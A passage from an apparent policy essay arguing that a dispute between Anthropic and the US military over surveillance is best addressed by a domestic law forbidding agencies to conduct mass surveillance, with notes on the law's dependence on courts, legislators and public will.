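None of these measures would have settled Anthropic's dispute, because an American company selling to the American military is not exporting. The collective remedy there is a domestic law forbidding agencies to carry out mass surveillance. A contract for "any lawful use" would then exclude mass surveillance without any company insisting on it, and an agency could not avoid the ban by changing suppliers or writing its own software. The law would still need courts or legislators with access to secret programmes. It would also depend on a majority that wants to restrain its own government, which developers may help create by testifying about what the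 tools can do.
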